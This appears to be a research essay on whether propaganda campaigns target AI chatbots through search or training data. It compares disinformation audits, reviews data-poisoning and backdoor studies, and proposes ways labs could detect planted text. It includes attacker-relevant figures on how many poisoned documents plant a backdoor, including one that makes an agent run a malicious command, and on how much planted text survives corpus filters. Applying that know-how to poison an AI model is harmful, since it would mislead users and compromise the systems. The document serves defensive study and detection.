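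In April 2025, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues tested NewsGuard's conclusion for their paper *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). They put 13 questions to four chatbots, eight times each, from Manchester and Bern. Five questions came from NewsGuard, three concerned claims that major news outlets had already debunked, and five concerned obscure claims the researchers had found only in Pravda stories.

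The think tank Demos looked at a different source, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a supposed human rights organisation under American and EU sanctions. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenary group, founded it. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that the researchers took 50 claims from ten of the Foundation's articles, including the claim that Ukraine puts dead soldiers' bodies into meat products. *AI Manipulation* (Miller, 2026) summarises the results of the audit, which Miller led.

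Most recently, the Global Disinformation Index tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large with questions about topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover.

| Audit | Questions | Answers | What the headline rate counts | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sadeghi and Blachez for NewsGuard, March 2025 | False claims spread by Pravda; full set unpublished | From ten chatbots | Answers that repeated the claim | 33% |
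| Alyukov and colleagues, October 2025 | 13, from widely debunked to obscure | 416 from four chatbots | Answers that confirmed the claim | 5% |
| Miller and others for Demos, July 2026 | Built on 50 claims, in three languages | 3,000 from five models | Answers that endorsed the claim or treated it as a legitimate part of the debate | 16.6% |
| Global Disinformation Index, October 2026 | Contested or false claims in known data voids | 128 from each of two models | Answers that repeated the claim, even with a warning | 70% and 71% |

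### Why the rates differ so much

Part of the difference comes from how the answers were scored. When Global Disinformation Index asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not, Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it could find no independent confirmation. That is a fairly good answer, but it still counts as repeating the claim. Mistral stated the claim as fact in 48% of the answers that repeated it, compared with 28% for Claude. As a share of all answers, that is about 34% for Mistral and 20% for Claude.

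The Demos figure could also be higher. In another 30.9% of answers, the models discussed the topic without telling the user that the source was sanctioned. Counting those as failures would raise the rate from 16.6% to 47.5%.

The choice of questions probably matters more. Global Disinformation Index chose topics because they lacked mainstream coverage, so its 70% rate measures how two models behave in a data void, not how often users encounter one. Alyukov and colleagues included topics with and without such coverage. None of the 96 answers about widely debunked claims cited a Pravda site, compared with 34 of the 320 answers to the other questions. The highest and lowest audit rates are therefore both consistent with models citing Pravda sites when mainstream coverage is lacking.

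The wording of a question also affects how chatbots answer. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, tested chatbots with 300 queries about the war in Ukraine. They cited Russian state-attributed sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% when the question was biased and 24% when it demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view. flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, a hostile but useful blog post about the Demos audit, notes that NewsGuard confirmed to a Swiss newspaper that it had worded its prompts so that a chatbot only had to agree with the falsehood in the question.

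Alyukov and colleagues also accuse NewsGuard of counting answers as repeating a claim even when they flagged it as disinformation. This seems inconsistent with the published breakdown, which lists debunks separately, although NewsGuard may have counted borderline answers in either category. Nobody outside NewsGuard can check this without the full prompts and scoring rules.

Timing may explain some of the gap between these two audits. Alyukov and colleagues asked their questions nearly seven weeks after NewsGuard published its report. By then the chatbots could find NewsGuard's debunking, and the companies had had time to fix the failures. Companies do make such fixes. After NPR shared failed queries from *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) with Microsoft, the company's search engine stopped producing AI summaries for them.

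NPR's experiment with NewsGuard also has a baseline that the four audits lack: the first page of ordinary search results. Six chatbots with web access debunked foreign falsehoods about three-quarters of the time across 30 questions. They left falsehoods unchallenged less often than the search results did, although the AI summaries above those results did worse than both. A list of links doesn't depend on what a chatbot's model learned in pretraining, so the state of the web alone can produce failures of this kind.

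### Which results bear on training

Very few of them do. Alyukov and colleagues let each chatbot decide whether to search, but they asked for a list of sources with links in every question, which encourages searching. The Global Disinformation Index was studying what the models found on the web. Miller attributes the Demos results to retrieval, which works "without touching the model at all", and NewsGuard's wording, mentioned earlier, also suggests retrieval.

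In tests by Alyukov and colleagues, Copilot cited Pravda sites in 28 of its 104 answers and ChatGPT-4o in none, even though the Copilot mode they tested ran on GPT-4o. If the two products share a model, they share its pretraining, so the difference probably comes from their search systems and settings. This comparison, which the study doesn't draw out, is the best evidence for retrieval. Copilot also confirmed false claims about as rarely as ChatGPT did, so citing a Pravda page did not usually mean confirming its claims.

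The sceptics' data-void explanation accounts well for the citations in these data, but less well for the false answers. Of the 21 answers that confirmed a false claim, 17 did not use a Pravda link to support it. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 and never cited Pravda. It may have found the claims on other sites, guessed, or learned them in training. The researchers doubt that the chatbots were inventing answers, because several went wrong on the same questions. But chatbots that tend to agree with whatever a question suggests would also make the same mistakes.

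Global Disinformation Index found something similar when it barred Claude from 191 sites. Those sites had appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers and afterwards appeared for only one, but the number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly changed (10 in one condition, 13 in the other). The sample is small, and training is unlikely to explain agreement with claims as recent as the one about Volnoye, which Russian state media reported in July 2026, a few weeks before the test.

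A more likely reason is that other sites carried the same claims. In *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained coders labelled 2,183 search results in nine languages. The study found that a blocklist of propaganda outlets missed most of the documents that supported Russian narratives, because mainstream sites also carried such material.

The Demos results are ambiguous because, as flyingpenguin points out, the researchers never checked whether the models had learned the claims in training or retrieved them while answering. The models cited the organisation's content through 437 links, so they clearly retrieved some of it, but a model can cite a page in support of a claim it would have made without it.

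### Propaganda written for people

Even if a model did learn a false claim in training, whoever published the claim may have been writing for human readers. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) identifies 118 million articles from state media in FineWeb, a large open web corpus. In several languages with little online text, these articles make up a substantial share of all the web data, reaching 17.8% in Uyghur. A model trained on this corpus would learn from a good deal of state media even if nobody had planned it.

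A government can also shape a corpus by removing text. Bergmanis and colleagues attribute the slant of Russian-language pages about the war to laws that suppress other views. NPR reports a study in *Nature* in which models gave more favourable answers about China's government when asked in Chinese than in English. The researchers found the same pattern for other countries with little media freedom, and they think state control of the media causes it. If they are right, propaganda and censorship do affect models, but a lab looking for planted documents would find none, because the corpus is slanted by the absence of articles that nobody was allowed to publish.

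Technical details that look like targeting can also have ordinary explanations. Miller reports that 98% of the audited pages let AI crawlers extract unlimited text. According to flyingpenguin, a standard WordPress plugin adds the setting that Demos treated as a sign of targeting, and the same setting appears on Demos's own page about the report.

Sceptics can also point to propaganda that apparently failed to get into a corpus, such as the Glassbridge news pages that Common Crawl archived without their article text.

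### Switching retrieval off and comparing models

A lab can test much of this itself, because it controls the search tool and keeps its old models. It should start by asking each question several times with search on and several times with search off. The repeats matter because answers can vary. When Global Disinformation Index asked Mistral about Volnoye eight times, it got four different kinds of answer. If a false claim appears only with search on, retrieval is the likely cause.

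If the model still repeats the claim with search off, it may have learned the claim, or it may be agreeing with the question. To tell these apart, the lab needs control claims that it has invented and that nobody has published. One real question was whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological laboratories in Armenia. A control could change the number and the country, once the lab has checked that no page in its corpus contains the altered claim. A model that accepts both versions equally often has probably not learned the published one.

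The next step is to compare checkpoints from two separate training runs, one whose data ends before the suspect text appeared and one whose data ends afterwards. Two checkpoints from a single run usually won't work, because labs shuffle their data and even an early checkpoint has been trained on some of the newest pages. The lab should preferably use checkpoints saved before conversational training, which can teach a model to reject a claim it learned in pretraining.

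Suppose the results looked like this:

| Model, with search off | Suspect claims accepted | Invented controls accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data ends before the claims appeared | 10% | 10% |
| Data ends after the claims appeared | 25% | 12% |

Acceptance of the suspect claims rose by 15 percentage points. Acceptance of the control claims rose by two, perhaps because the newer model is more agreeable in general. The remaining 13 points are the estimated effect of text published between the two cut-offs. By a standard calculation, the lab would need roughly 100 separate claims to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 25%, and more to compare that rise precisely with the controls. Asking 13 questions eight times each would not provide as much evidence, because a model tends to give similar answers to the same question.

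The propaganda could have had an effect even if the result is flat, because fact-checks that appeared between the two cut-offs could have cancelled it out. NPR reports that Morgan Wack, a digital persuasion researcher at the University of Zurich, and other researchers found that fact-checking articles can greatly improve models' answers once they enter the training data. The lab could look separately at claims that nobody had debunked by the later cut-off.

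A rise would show that something published in the interval had changed the model. The cause could be the suspect pages or honest articles that quoted them. The lab could narrow this down by removing the suspect pages and retraining, at the cost described earlier.

### When someone creates the void

A data void and a deliberate campaign can occur together. Alyukov and colleagues argue that if Russian actors had successfully groomed the models, Pravda citations would appear across all kinds of questions, but they appeared almost entirely on obscure ones. However, someone trying to influence chatbots would do well to choose obscure subjects, because there is less material to compete with. Both explanations predict this pattern, so we can't use it to decide between them.

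An invented event is also a data void from the start, because no reliable outlet covers something that didn't happen, such as the capture of a village, at least until a fact-checker notices the claim. Whoever makes up the story creates the void and fills it at the same time. NewsGuard's co-chief executive, Crovitz, has also blamed voids, in *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*. The two sides disagree less about how the falsehoods reach an answer than about whether anyone is exploiting that route on purpose.

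Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that a campaign could target data voids but doubt that Pravda does. The network republishes pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media cover the subject, and they would expect a campaign aimed at voids to be more selective. Their reasoning is plausible, but it isn't strong evidence, because copying everything takes little effort and still fills whatever voids exist. A better test would compare the network's articles with everything its sources published. If the network picked little-covered stories more often than chance, that would suggest deliberate exploitation.

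Many voids have ordinary causes. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), by the Washington think tank FDD, found state-aligned media in 57% of chatbots' answers about three international conflicts. That figure depends heavily on counting Al Jazeera, which appeared in 52% of the answers. FDD's explanation is that state outlets are free to read, while many Western newspapers use paywalls or block AI crawlers. It cites a study in which 71% of major news sites blocked AI systems from retrieving their articles. A subject that newspapers cover well can therefore still be a void for a chatbot that can't retrieve their articles.

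| Observation | What it favours |
| --- | --- |
| The false claim disappears when search is off | Retrieval |
| A model trained before the claim appeared accepts it just as often, with search off | Agreement with the question, or guessing |
| Acceptance rises only in models trained later, and falls when the lab removes the suspect pages and retrains | Training on those pages, whoever they were meant for |
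| Sites with no common slant supply the answers on a poorly covered topic | An ordinary data void |
| Reliable articles exist, but publishers block the crawler | An ordinary data void |
| A network picks little-covered stories more often than its sources do | Deliberate exploitation of voids |
| An invented name or event first appears on several seemingly unrelated sites at once | A void that someone created |

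A lab with good crawl records could search its corpus for the first appearance of an invented name. It would still have to rule out an ordinary hoax that other sites copied within hours.

Even a void that someone clearly created would be better evidence of an attempt to influence search than of an attempt to influence training. People ask about a village's supposed capture in the weeks after it is reported, when a chatbot can retrieve the story but no model has yet trained on it. Influencing training would better suit a campaign about a subject that stays relevant for years, such as the origins of a war or a company's reputation, but most such subjects already have plenty of reliable coverage.

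## How large a trace a successful campaign must leave

A lab's chance of finding a campaign in its corpus depends partly on how much text the campaign needs. If changing a model takes a fixed share of the corpus, a campaign against a large model has to be very large, and a lab should be able to see it in counts of sites, claims or dates. If a fixed number of documents is enough, the same campaign becomes harder to see as corpora grow.

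There is good evidence that a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough, but it comes from studies of hidden behaviour triggered by a secret phrase. Changing a model's opinion seems to take more text.

### From a share to a number

Researchers used to measure planted text as a share of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues trained models with up to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were planted. In one test, the planted text imitated conversations that always favoured one product over a rival, or a false fact over a true one. The models still leaned towards the planted answers after conversational training.

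In that corpus, 0.1% is 100 million tokens, and in a corpus of ten trillion tokens it would be ten billion. The researchers considered that share practical because they estimated that someone tampering with Wikipedia could reach 0.27% of a common training corpus. But tampering on that scale would leave a vast number of edits in Wikipedia's public log.

The researchers tried smaller shares of the corpus only for their most effective attack, a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger in the text the model reads. This backdoor made the model produce gibberish, and it worked with 0.001% of the corpus.

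In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested whether the poisoned share of the training data matters. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on 6 to 260 billion tokens, and again planted a gibberish backdoor. The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 planted documents, but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for a 600-million-weight model trained on the standard amount of text, and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-weight model.

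Despite their different headline figures, both studies are consistent with a threshold of a few hundred thousand tokens for producing gibberish. In the earlier study, 0.001% of the corpus was 1 million tokens, and 100,000 tokens was not clearly enough. In the later one, 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens and 100 documents about 170,000.

Teaching a model to produce gibberish after a trigger is very different from changing its opinion. A rare trigger hardly appears in ordinary text, so little else in the corpus teaches the model a different response to it, whereas a planted claim about a war has to compete with thousands of honest articles. The AI company Anthropic, which took part in the study, limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes effects. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoor would survive conversational training.

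A more complicated backdoor needs far more documents. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a backdoor that would make a computer-operating model run a malicious command when it met a trigger. Their models had 0.6 to 4 billion weights and went through full conversational and tool-use training. The table shows the share of prompts for which the command appeared in at least one of 32 attempts.

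| Planted documents | Combinations of model and trigger tested | Prompts on which the attack worked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 250 | 5 | 0% |
| 2,500 | 4 | 0–1.4% |
| 50,000 | 3 | 0.6–20.8% |
| About 500,000 | 6 | 2.1–92.7% |

The middle rows are noisy because the researchers trained each of those models only once. Even so, 250 documents is not a general threshold. The attack became more effective in larger models when the planted share stayed at 0.1%, so results from small models may understate the risk to large ones. The 2026 experiments don't settle this, because they used smaller models than Souly and colleagues did.

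Making a model worse at everything probably takes even more text. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) measured how much planted text harmed a model's predictions of ordinary text. The damage grew roughly as a power of the planted text's share of the training data, and the experiments had to use larger shares than backdoor studies do.

### How much text changes a preference

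Graf and colleagues tested opinions more directly. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights and planted short exchanges in the training data that favoured Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. They measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to a statement favouring the promoted company than to the same statement with the names swapped. A model with no preference would do so about 50% of the time.

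When 0.1% of the training text was planted, the largest model's score rose from 52.5% to 71.5%. After instruction tuning, in which a model learns from examples of good answers, the score fell to 54.0%, compared with 51.3% for a model trained without planted text. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect after tuning, while the two largest kept less than 15%. The test had only 20 questions for each pair of companies, so a difference of two or three points could easily be chance.

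The researchers set the planted text as a share of the corpus, but the size of each corpus makes it possible to work out the number of tokens:

| Model | Planted share | Planted tokens | Change before tuning | Change after tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 65 million weights | 0.01% | 260,000 | +9.5 points | +5.5 points |
| 709 million weights | 0.001% | 280,000 | +11.1 points | +1.5 points |
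| 65 million weights | 0.1% | 2.6 million | +18.6 points | +7.4 points |
| 709 million weights | 0.01% | 2.8 million | +17.6 points | +2.7 points |

Before tuning, similar amounts of planted text had similar effects on the two models, even though the text made up a ten times smaller share of the larger model's corpus. This suggests that amount matters more than share for preferences too, at least in models this small. But tuning removed much more of the effect from the larger model, so a campaign against a finished chatbot may need far more text than these figures suggest.

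The form of the planted text also matters, though the studies disagree about how. In Graf and colleagues' largest model, exchanges without any question-and-answer labels no longer had any effect after tuning. Hu and colleagues found that the effect of documents stating the planted rule in ordinary prose survived later training much better than the effect of imitation conversations. A lab therefore can't limit its search to text that looks like a chat.

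There may be no single threshold even for one kind of claim. *Layer of Truth* (2025) reports that when a model's pretraining was continued on false statements, its answers tended to flip abruptly rather than change gradually, and it adopted some claims more readily than others after the same exposure. When all the new text was false, a shift appeared after about 100,000 tokens. A campaign that stopped just short of such a flip could leave plenty of text in the corpus without visibly changing the model.

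### Counting back from 250 comments

Few planted documents reach the finished corpus, so a campaign has to publish many more than it needs. For reader comments, Graf and colleagues put the chance of inclusion at about 0.13%. For 250 comments to survive, someone would therefore have to attempt about 250 ÷ 0.0013, or roughly 190,000, placements on randomly chosen pages. Most of those attempts would fail at once, because few pages have comments. The table follows the rest through the pipeline:

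| Stage | Planted comments left |
| --- | --- |
| On pages that the crawler fetched | 6,300 |
| In the extracted text | 4,500 |
| After rules on address, length, symbols and repetition | 1,300 |
| After the English-language filter | 530 |
| After the quality classifier | 250 |

The number of attempts could well be higher. Fewer than a quarter of the pages with comments had forms that anyone could use without an account. The estimate also starts from pages Common Crawl had already fetched, so it leaves out comments on pages the crawler never visits.

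A bigger problem with using 250 as the target is that the planted comments were much shorter than Souly and colleagues' documents. The comments averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens, while the documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If success depends on the number of planted tokens, it would take about 8,400 surviving comments to match 250 of those documents, and about 210,000 posted ones. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model instead needs a certain number of training steps that include planted text. In that case a short comment might count for as much as a long document, but nobody has tested this with comments.

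Some labs rewrite pages before training, which removes some kinds of planted text much better than others. When Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite documents containing planted text, claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3% of the documents, while strings of random characters survived in 1.2%. At those rates, rewriting would remove most gibberish backdoors but leave the claim intact in about 160 of the 250 comments.

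The share of documents that survives filtering also depends heavily on the pipeline. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied tools that opponents of AI run openly to waste crawlers' time or spoil training data. One of them serves fluent text and code with deliberate errors. The filters used for three public corpora kept 50.8% of its text for C4, 13.0% for FineWeb and 0.1% for DCLM. At those rates, 250 surviving documents would require about 500, 1,900 or 250,000 captured pages, respectively.

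A lab should therefore measure its own survival rate by passing harmless marked text through its filters. Zhang, Rando and colleagues suggest a similar test for the model itself, in which a developer would plant harmless backdoors in different amounts and see which remained at the end of training. This would provide evidence about models much larger than outside researchers can afford to train.

### What the discarded pages contain

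In Olmo 3's final mix, 250 documents would make up about one in every 12.6 million documents. The detectors that compare meanings already struggled to detect much less diluted campaigns when each source posted only occasionally. But about 24 comments would be discarded for every one that survived, based on Graf and colleagues' figures.

The discarded comments should look much like the ones that remain, because the filters accept or reject whole pages. Graf and colleagues had a language model revise its comments over several rounds to help them pass the filters, but the share that passed didn't significantly improve. A lab that finds one suspicious comment in its corpus could search the raw crawl and the rejected pages for the same claim, then check how many sites carried it and when it appeared. Several thousand matching comments on unrelated sites would be much stronger evidence of coordination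 than a few hundred.

Without a lead, the raw crawl is less useful than the final mix because a random sample of it would be less likely to include one of these comments. Olmo 3's raw text has about 80 times as many documents as its final mix but would contain only about 25 times as many of the comments.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found an example of how much evidence filtering can remove. One of the tools they studied traps crawlers in an endless series of nonsense pages. They knew that Common Crawl had captured 36 of these pages in two of its 2025 crawls, so they searched the parts of FineWeb built from those crawls. They found only one of the pages among more than 443 million documents. Its timestamp matched the Common Crawl capture to the second, confirming its origin. Someone with only the finished corpus would have had one strange page and no reason to think the crawls had captured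 others.

The tool that serves deliberate errors writes new text for every request, so searching for copies of a known page would find nothing. The researchers could identify its pages only through crawl records. To detect this kind of campaign, a lab needs each page's address and fetch time as well as its text.

Keeping all this would take a lot of storage, but probably not too much for a large lab. If extracted text averaged two kilobytes per document after compression, Olmo 3's 252.6 billion raw documents would take up about 500 terabytes. A lab that relies on Common Crawl can retrieve the original pages from the archive, but it still needs its own record of what each filter rejected. The lab may have the only copy of pages that its own crawler collected.

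### Comparing captures of the same page

Graf and colleagues also propose comparing captures of the same page from different crawls and flagging those with new comments. A lab would extract the text of both captures and isolate the text that appears only in the later one. It could then group the additions from many pages by the claims they contain.

A single new comment on an old article is weak evidence of planting, because people often comment on old articles. But suppose that in one month, forty old pages about travel, cookery and football each gained a comment accusing the same relief group of theft. If the group had not been in the news, this would be unlikely to be a coincidence. Comparing new comments across pages can therefore reveal a planted comment even when the article around it is long and genuine.

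The lab needs at least two captures of a page, which it often won't have from consecutive months. *ClueWeb22* (2022) found that Common Crawl's snapshots for July and August 2022 shared many domains but few individual pages. More pages recur over several years. *CCAligned* (2019) started with 169.4 billion documents from 68 snapshots and had 29.6 billion left after keeping one for each address. That is an average of almost six captures per address, although some were repeats within a single snapshot.

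A lab could estimate how often its crawler returns to the same places. Paris and colleagues show that Common Crawl's published counts are enough to model how quickly successive snapshots add new addresses. But they fitted the model to whole domains, so a lab couldn't use it to identify individual pages to compare.

Removing duplicates can destroy the evidence. CCAligned kept the longest version of each page, and Olmo 3's developers kept the most recent. On a page that gathers comments over time, either rule will tend to keep the version with the planted comment and discard the clean one. A lab that wants to compare versions of a page has to save the earlier ones before removing duplicates.

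Comparing captures also won't expose a website that someone built for the campaign, because the site has no earlier version without the planted text. Registration and hosting records are more useful for those sites.

### When fewer attempts are enough

The figure of 190,000 attempts assumes that someone posts comments on random pages. A person who controls a website doesn't need to find pages that accept comments. If their pages survived extraction and filtering at the same rate as the simulated comments, they would need about 6,300 pages to get 250 into the corpus. The Pravda network already has several times that number in Common Crawl, although deduplication would probably remove a larger share of its pages than of the simulated comments.

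An attacker may need even fewer attempts with code. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found that the filters for StarCoder2, a code model, kept 93.6% of the deliberately faulty code and 95.0% of ordinary GitHub code. At that rate, about 270 files would be enough if they were in public repositories that the lab collected. The filters would reject very few of the faulty files, so keeping rejected files would help the lab much less than it would with comments.

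Graf and colleagues argue that a language with little online text is easier to saturate. This is plausible if a campaign's success depends on the share of text it plants. In a language with 100 million tokens on the web, 0.1% is only 100,000 tokens, or about 60 documents as long as those in Souly and colleagues' experiments. But if success depends on the number of documents, the campaign would still need all 250, which would make up 0.4% of the language's text. A lab would have a much better chance of noticing them there than in English, especially if it employed people who could read the language.

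A narrow topic should also need less planted text because there is less other text to compete with, but the direct evidence for this is thin. In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) fine-tuned small models on toxic responses to prompts in African American Vernacular English. The models became more toxic when prompted in that dialect, but much less so when prompted in standard American English. This is evidence that planted text can have a narrow effect, but the study doesn't show that a narrow effect takes fewer documents.

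*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes further training of an 8-billion-weight model on 40 false facts. The model's belief rate rose from 8% with one document per fact to 28% with 100, but only to 32% with 500. Pretraining would probably require more documents, because they would be mixed with far more unrelated text.

For a narrow topic, the lab should compare the number of suspicious documents with the number of other documents on that topic. A hundred planted articles about a little-known relief group might outnumber all the genuine ones, and a count of articles that name the group would show a sudden jump. A hundred planted articles about NATO would be hard to detect among millions of others, but they would also be much less likely to change what a model said about NATO. A backdoor with a rare trigger phrase avoids this trade-off, because little other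 text contains the phrase and the lab doesn't know which phrase to count.

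## What would show that language models were the intended readers

A sudden jump in the number of articles about a little-known relief group would not show that they were written for language models. The group's critics might have started a petition, or a content farm might have noticed a popular search term. Even if registration records tied all the articles to one operator, that operator might have intended them only for human readers.

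Investigators examine pages for signs that they were written for language models. The main signs are high output with few human visitors, pages that crawlers can read easily but people find hard to use, files written for language models, headlines phrased as user questions, text shaped like training examples, and publication timed to crawls. A sign helps only if it is more common on pages written for models than on other pages. A lab can check this using pages from operators who have revealed their aim in contracts or public statements. Most of these operators either had to disclose their work by law or wanted attention for it, so a covert campaign might look different.

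### A contract that names chatbots

Brad Parscale, a former campaign manager for Donald Trump, runs Clock Tower X, an American consultancy that works for the Israeli government. The Quincy Institute's *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that his first agreement called for "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". According to the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites*, Parscale confirmed that he was using the sites to influence search results and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

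Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) reports that the alum's team built nine websites, simulated which content chatbots would be likely to pick up, and tested the sites on an imitation AI platform. The team found that AI platforms were most likely to pick up information based on solid sources. If that is right, an operator who writes for chatbots has a reason to produce pages that look like careful research. The researchers who suspected Pravda of grooming models relied partly on how badly its sites served people, and pages like these would lack that clue.

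Clock Tower X was writing for people as well as machines. According to Truthout, its agreement required at least 80% of its content to suit Gen Z audiences on TikTok, YouTube, podcasts and similar outlets, and set a minimum of 50 million impressions a month.

A contract can also omit the intended audience. When Clock Tower X (2026) filed an updated agreement in June, the schedule listed seven monthly payments of $4.5 million for "Digital Advertising", and the firm described the work as support for a campaign against antisemitism. The filing did not disclose that chatbots were a target.

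### The Hanover Institute

On 6 August 2026, a website in the name of the Hanover Institute for Public Policy began publishing reports about Israel, the Palestinians and antisemitism. By 14 August it had published 124, totaling more than 560,000 words, according to The Guardian's *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel* (2026). Seventy-three came out in two days. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 37 hours to read them all.

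The institute apparently is not a legal entity, and its site lists no physical address, staff names or authors. All but one of the 124 headlines open with a question, such as "Is Anti-Zionism Antisemitism?" The reports cite real sources in a neutral tone, but they consistently soften criticism of Israel. Twenty note that no court has ruled on an accusation, and 55 attribute casualty or aid figures to "a party to the events". One study of antisemitic comments on Facebook pages appears 454 times across 88 reports, including reports on land registration and the Gaza death toll.

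A language model probably wrote most of the text. Gault (2026), in *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results*, ran three reports through a detection tool, which classified everything except the bibliographies as machine-written. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026) tested 12 others with a different tool, which classified all of them as machine-written, 11 with high confidence.

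A notice at the foot of every page states that Piro, a New York media company, distributes the material for the Israeli government. Piro also filed the site with the US Justice Department under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people working for foreign governments to disclose that work. Its two work orders total $1 million, although The Jerusalem Post cautions that the filings show the contracts' value, not what anyone paid.

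The evidence about the intended readers is less direct. Piro sells a service called AI Story Optimization and promises to "author content engineered for how LLMs evaluate credibility". The site also carried an llms.txt file, which tells AI systems what a website contains and how to read it. The Guardian found that the original file was the stock version from Res, a platform that helps companies get chatbots to cite them. Res's founder had registered as Piro's subcontractor on the Israeli account two weeks before the first report appeared.

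Piro's filings, however, don't mention chatbots. The larger work order, attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Exhibit A to Registration Statement* (2026), is for a $900,000 "Digital Storytelling Pilot", including $480,000 for producing and supervising videos. Piro, Inc.'s *Registration Statement* (2026) lists the audience as "General Public". The firm's co-founder, Daniel Rosenberg, told Politico that the purpose was to put accurate facts into the public record and counter misinformation. A month earlier, he had advertised on LinkedIn that the firm could influence chatbots, but as a service for brands.

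The case that Hanover was writing for chatbots still seems strong. It hired one firm that sells influence over chatbots' answers, brought in the founder of another and published on the second firm's platform, which would be odd if it didn't want chatbots to use the result. But this argument depends much more on who the suppliers were than on what the pages looked like.

### What each sign is worth

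**High output and few visitors** are weak evidence that a site was written for language models. Most of Clock Tower X's sites averaged a few hundred unique visitors a month, so low traffic does appear in a case with a documented aim. But material meant for people often fails to attract an audience too, as millions of abandoned blogs show. The Washington Examiner notes that the firm's YouTube and Rumble channels, which were presumably for people, also attracted few viewers. High output is no better as evidence, since news agencies have always published more than anyone could read, and a small content farm can now do the same with a language model.

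**Pages easy for crawlers and poor for people.** The Pravda sites served people badly but had a sitemap that listed their pages for crawlers. This combination can arise without any targeting, because standard publishing software produces sitemaps automatically and a neglected website can easily be awkward for people but simple for a program to read. Hanover's site lacked this sign. Nick Cleveland-Stout, a Quincy Institute researcher who studied it, told The Guardian that the design looked good and that only closer reading showed that some of it made little sense.

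**Files written for language models.** An llms.txt file should be better evidence if somebody chose to write it, because it has no human audience. Hanover's first file didn't describe the institute, which suggests that the platform supplied it and nobody at Piro wrote any of it. Somebody later replaced it with a file written for the site, and that deliberate choice is good evidence that they wanted AI systems to read the reports. However, software companies publish such files so that coding assistants can read their manuals, and a shop or a university could also want AI systems to read its pages.

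**Headlines phrased as user questions.** People type questions into both search engines and chatbots, and publishers have long written headlines to match. Alice Lee, an analyst at NewsGuard, told Responsible Statecraft that Hanover seemed designed to reach curious Americans through either one. A lab could check whether a site's headlines are more like the long, conversational questions people ask chatbots than the short phrases they typically type into search engines. This test might work only for a while, because search engines now answer conversational questions too.

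**Text shaped like training examples.** Someone trying to influence training might imitate the questions and answers that developers use in conversational training, as Graf and colleagues did. But help pages, forums and exam guides also have this form. Hanover's reports are instead essays that average about 4,500 words. A lab can infer little from the absence of this form, because Hu and colleagues found that ordinary prose could have a more lasting effect than imitation conversations.

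**Publication timed to crawls.** If each of Common Crawl's monthly crawls lasted two weeks, about half of all new pages would appear during one by chance. Text that repeatedly appears just before a crawl and disappears just after it would be a better sign of deliberate timing, though a site that rotates its advertisements or front-page stories could sometimes produce the same pattern. Hanover's reports went up after the July crawl had closed and stayed up, so they show no sign of being timed to a crawl.

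The dates printed on a page don't reliably show when it was published. The Hanover Institute's *Do the Rothschilds Control the World’s Banks?* (2026) is dated 7 July, a month before the site began publishing, and marked as updated on 6 August. The earlier date may be when someone drafted it. A lab would need its own fetch records to know when the page first existed.

That report also shows how easily subject matter can mislead an investigator. The institute put 20 questions about the Rothschild conspiracy theory to ChatGPT and to Reddit's search. ChatGPT rejected the theory every time, while Reddit's results supported it by about seven to one. NewsGuard and Demos run similar tests to expose propaganda, so an interest in chatbots' answers does not by itself show a wish to change them.

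### Activists who say what they are doing

Poison Fountain is a project that openly tries to damage AI models by getting false material into their training data. According to SC Media, it encourages website owners to add links that lead AI crawlers to corrupted data. Its faulty code passed the StarCoder2 filters almost as often as ordinary code did.

Poison Fountain's output exists mainly for crawlers to collect, which isn't known to be true of any of the Israeli-funded sites. A lab could look for this by fetching a page as an ordinary visitor would and comparing it with the crawler's copy. If the crawler received an essay that visitors never see, someone probably meant it for a machine. The machine might be a search engine, however, because spammers have long shown search crawlers different pages from the ones people get. Some sites also send crawlers a simplified page that loads faster.

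Text that no person was meant to read may still not be an attempt to change a model. Someone who traps crawlers in nonsense pages, for example, may only want to slow them down. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues studied the actions against AI discussed in Reddit communities devoted to the conflict over it. More than half targeted crawling or training data, mainly by altering images so that models would learn the wrong things from them. Only 4.6% involved data poisoning. Many of these people seem to want to affect training to protect their own work, rather than to change what models say about the world.

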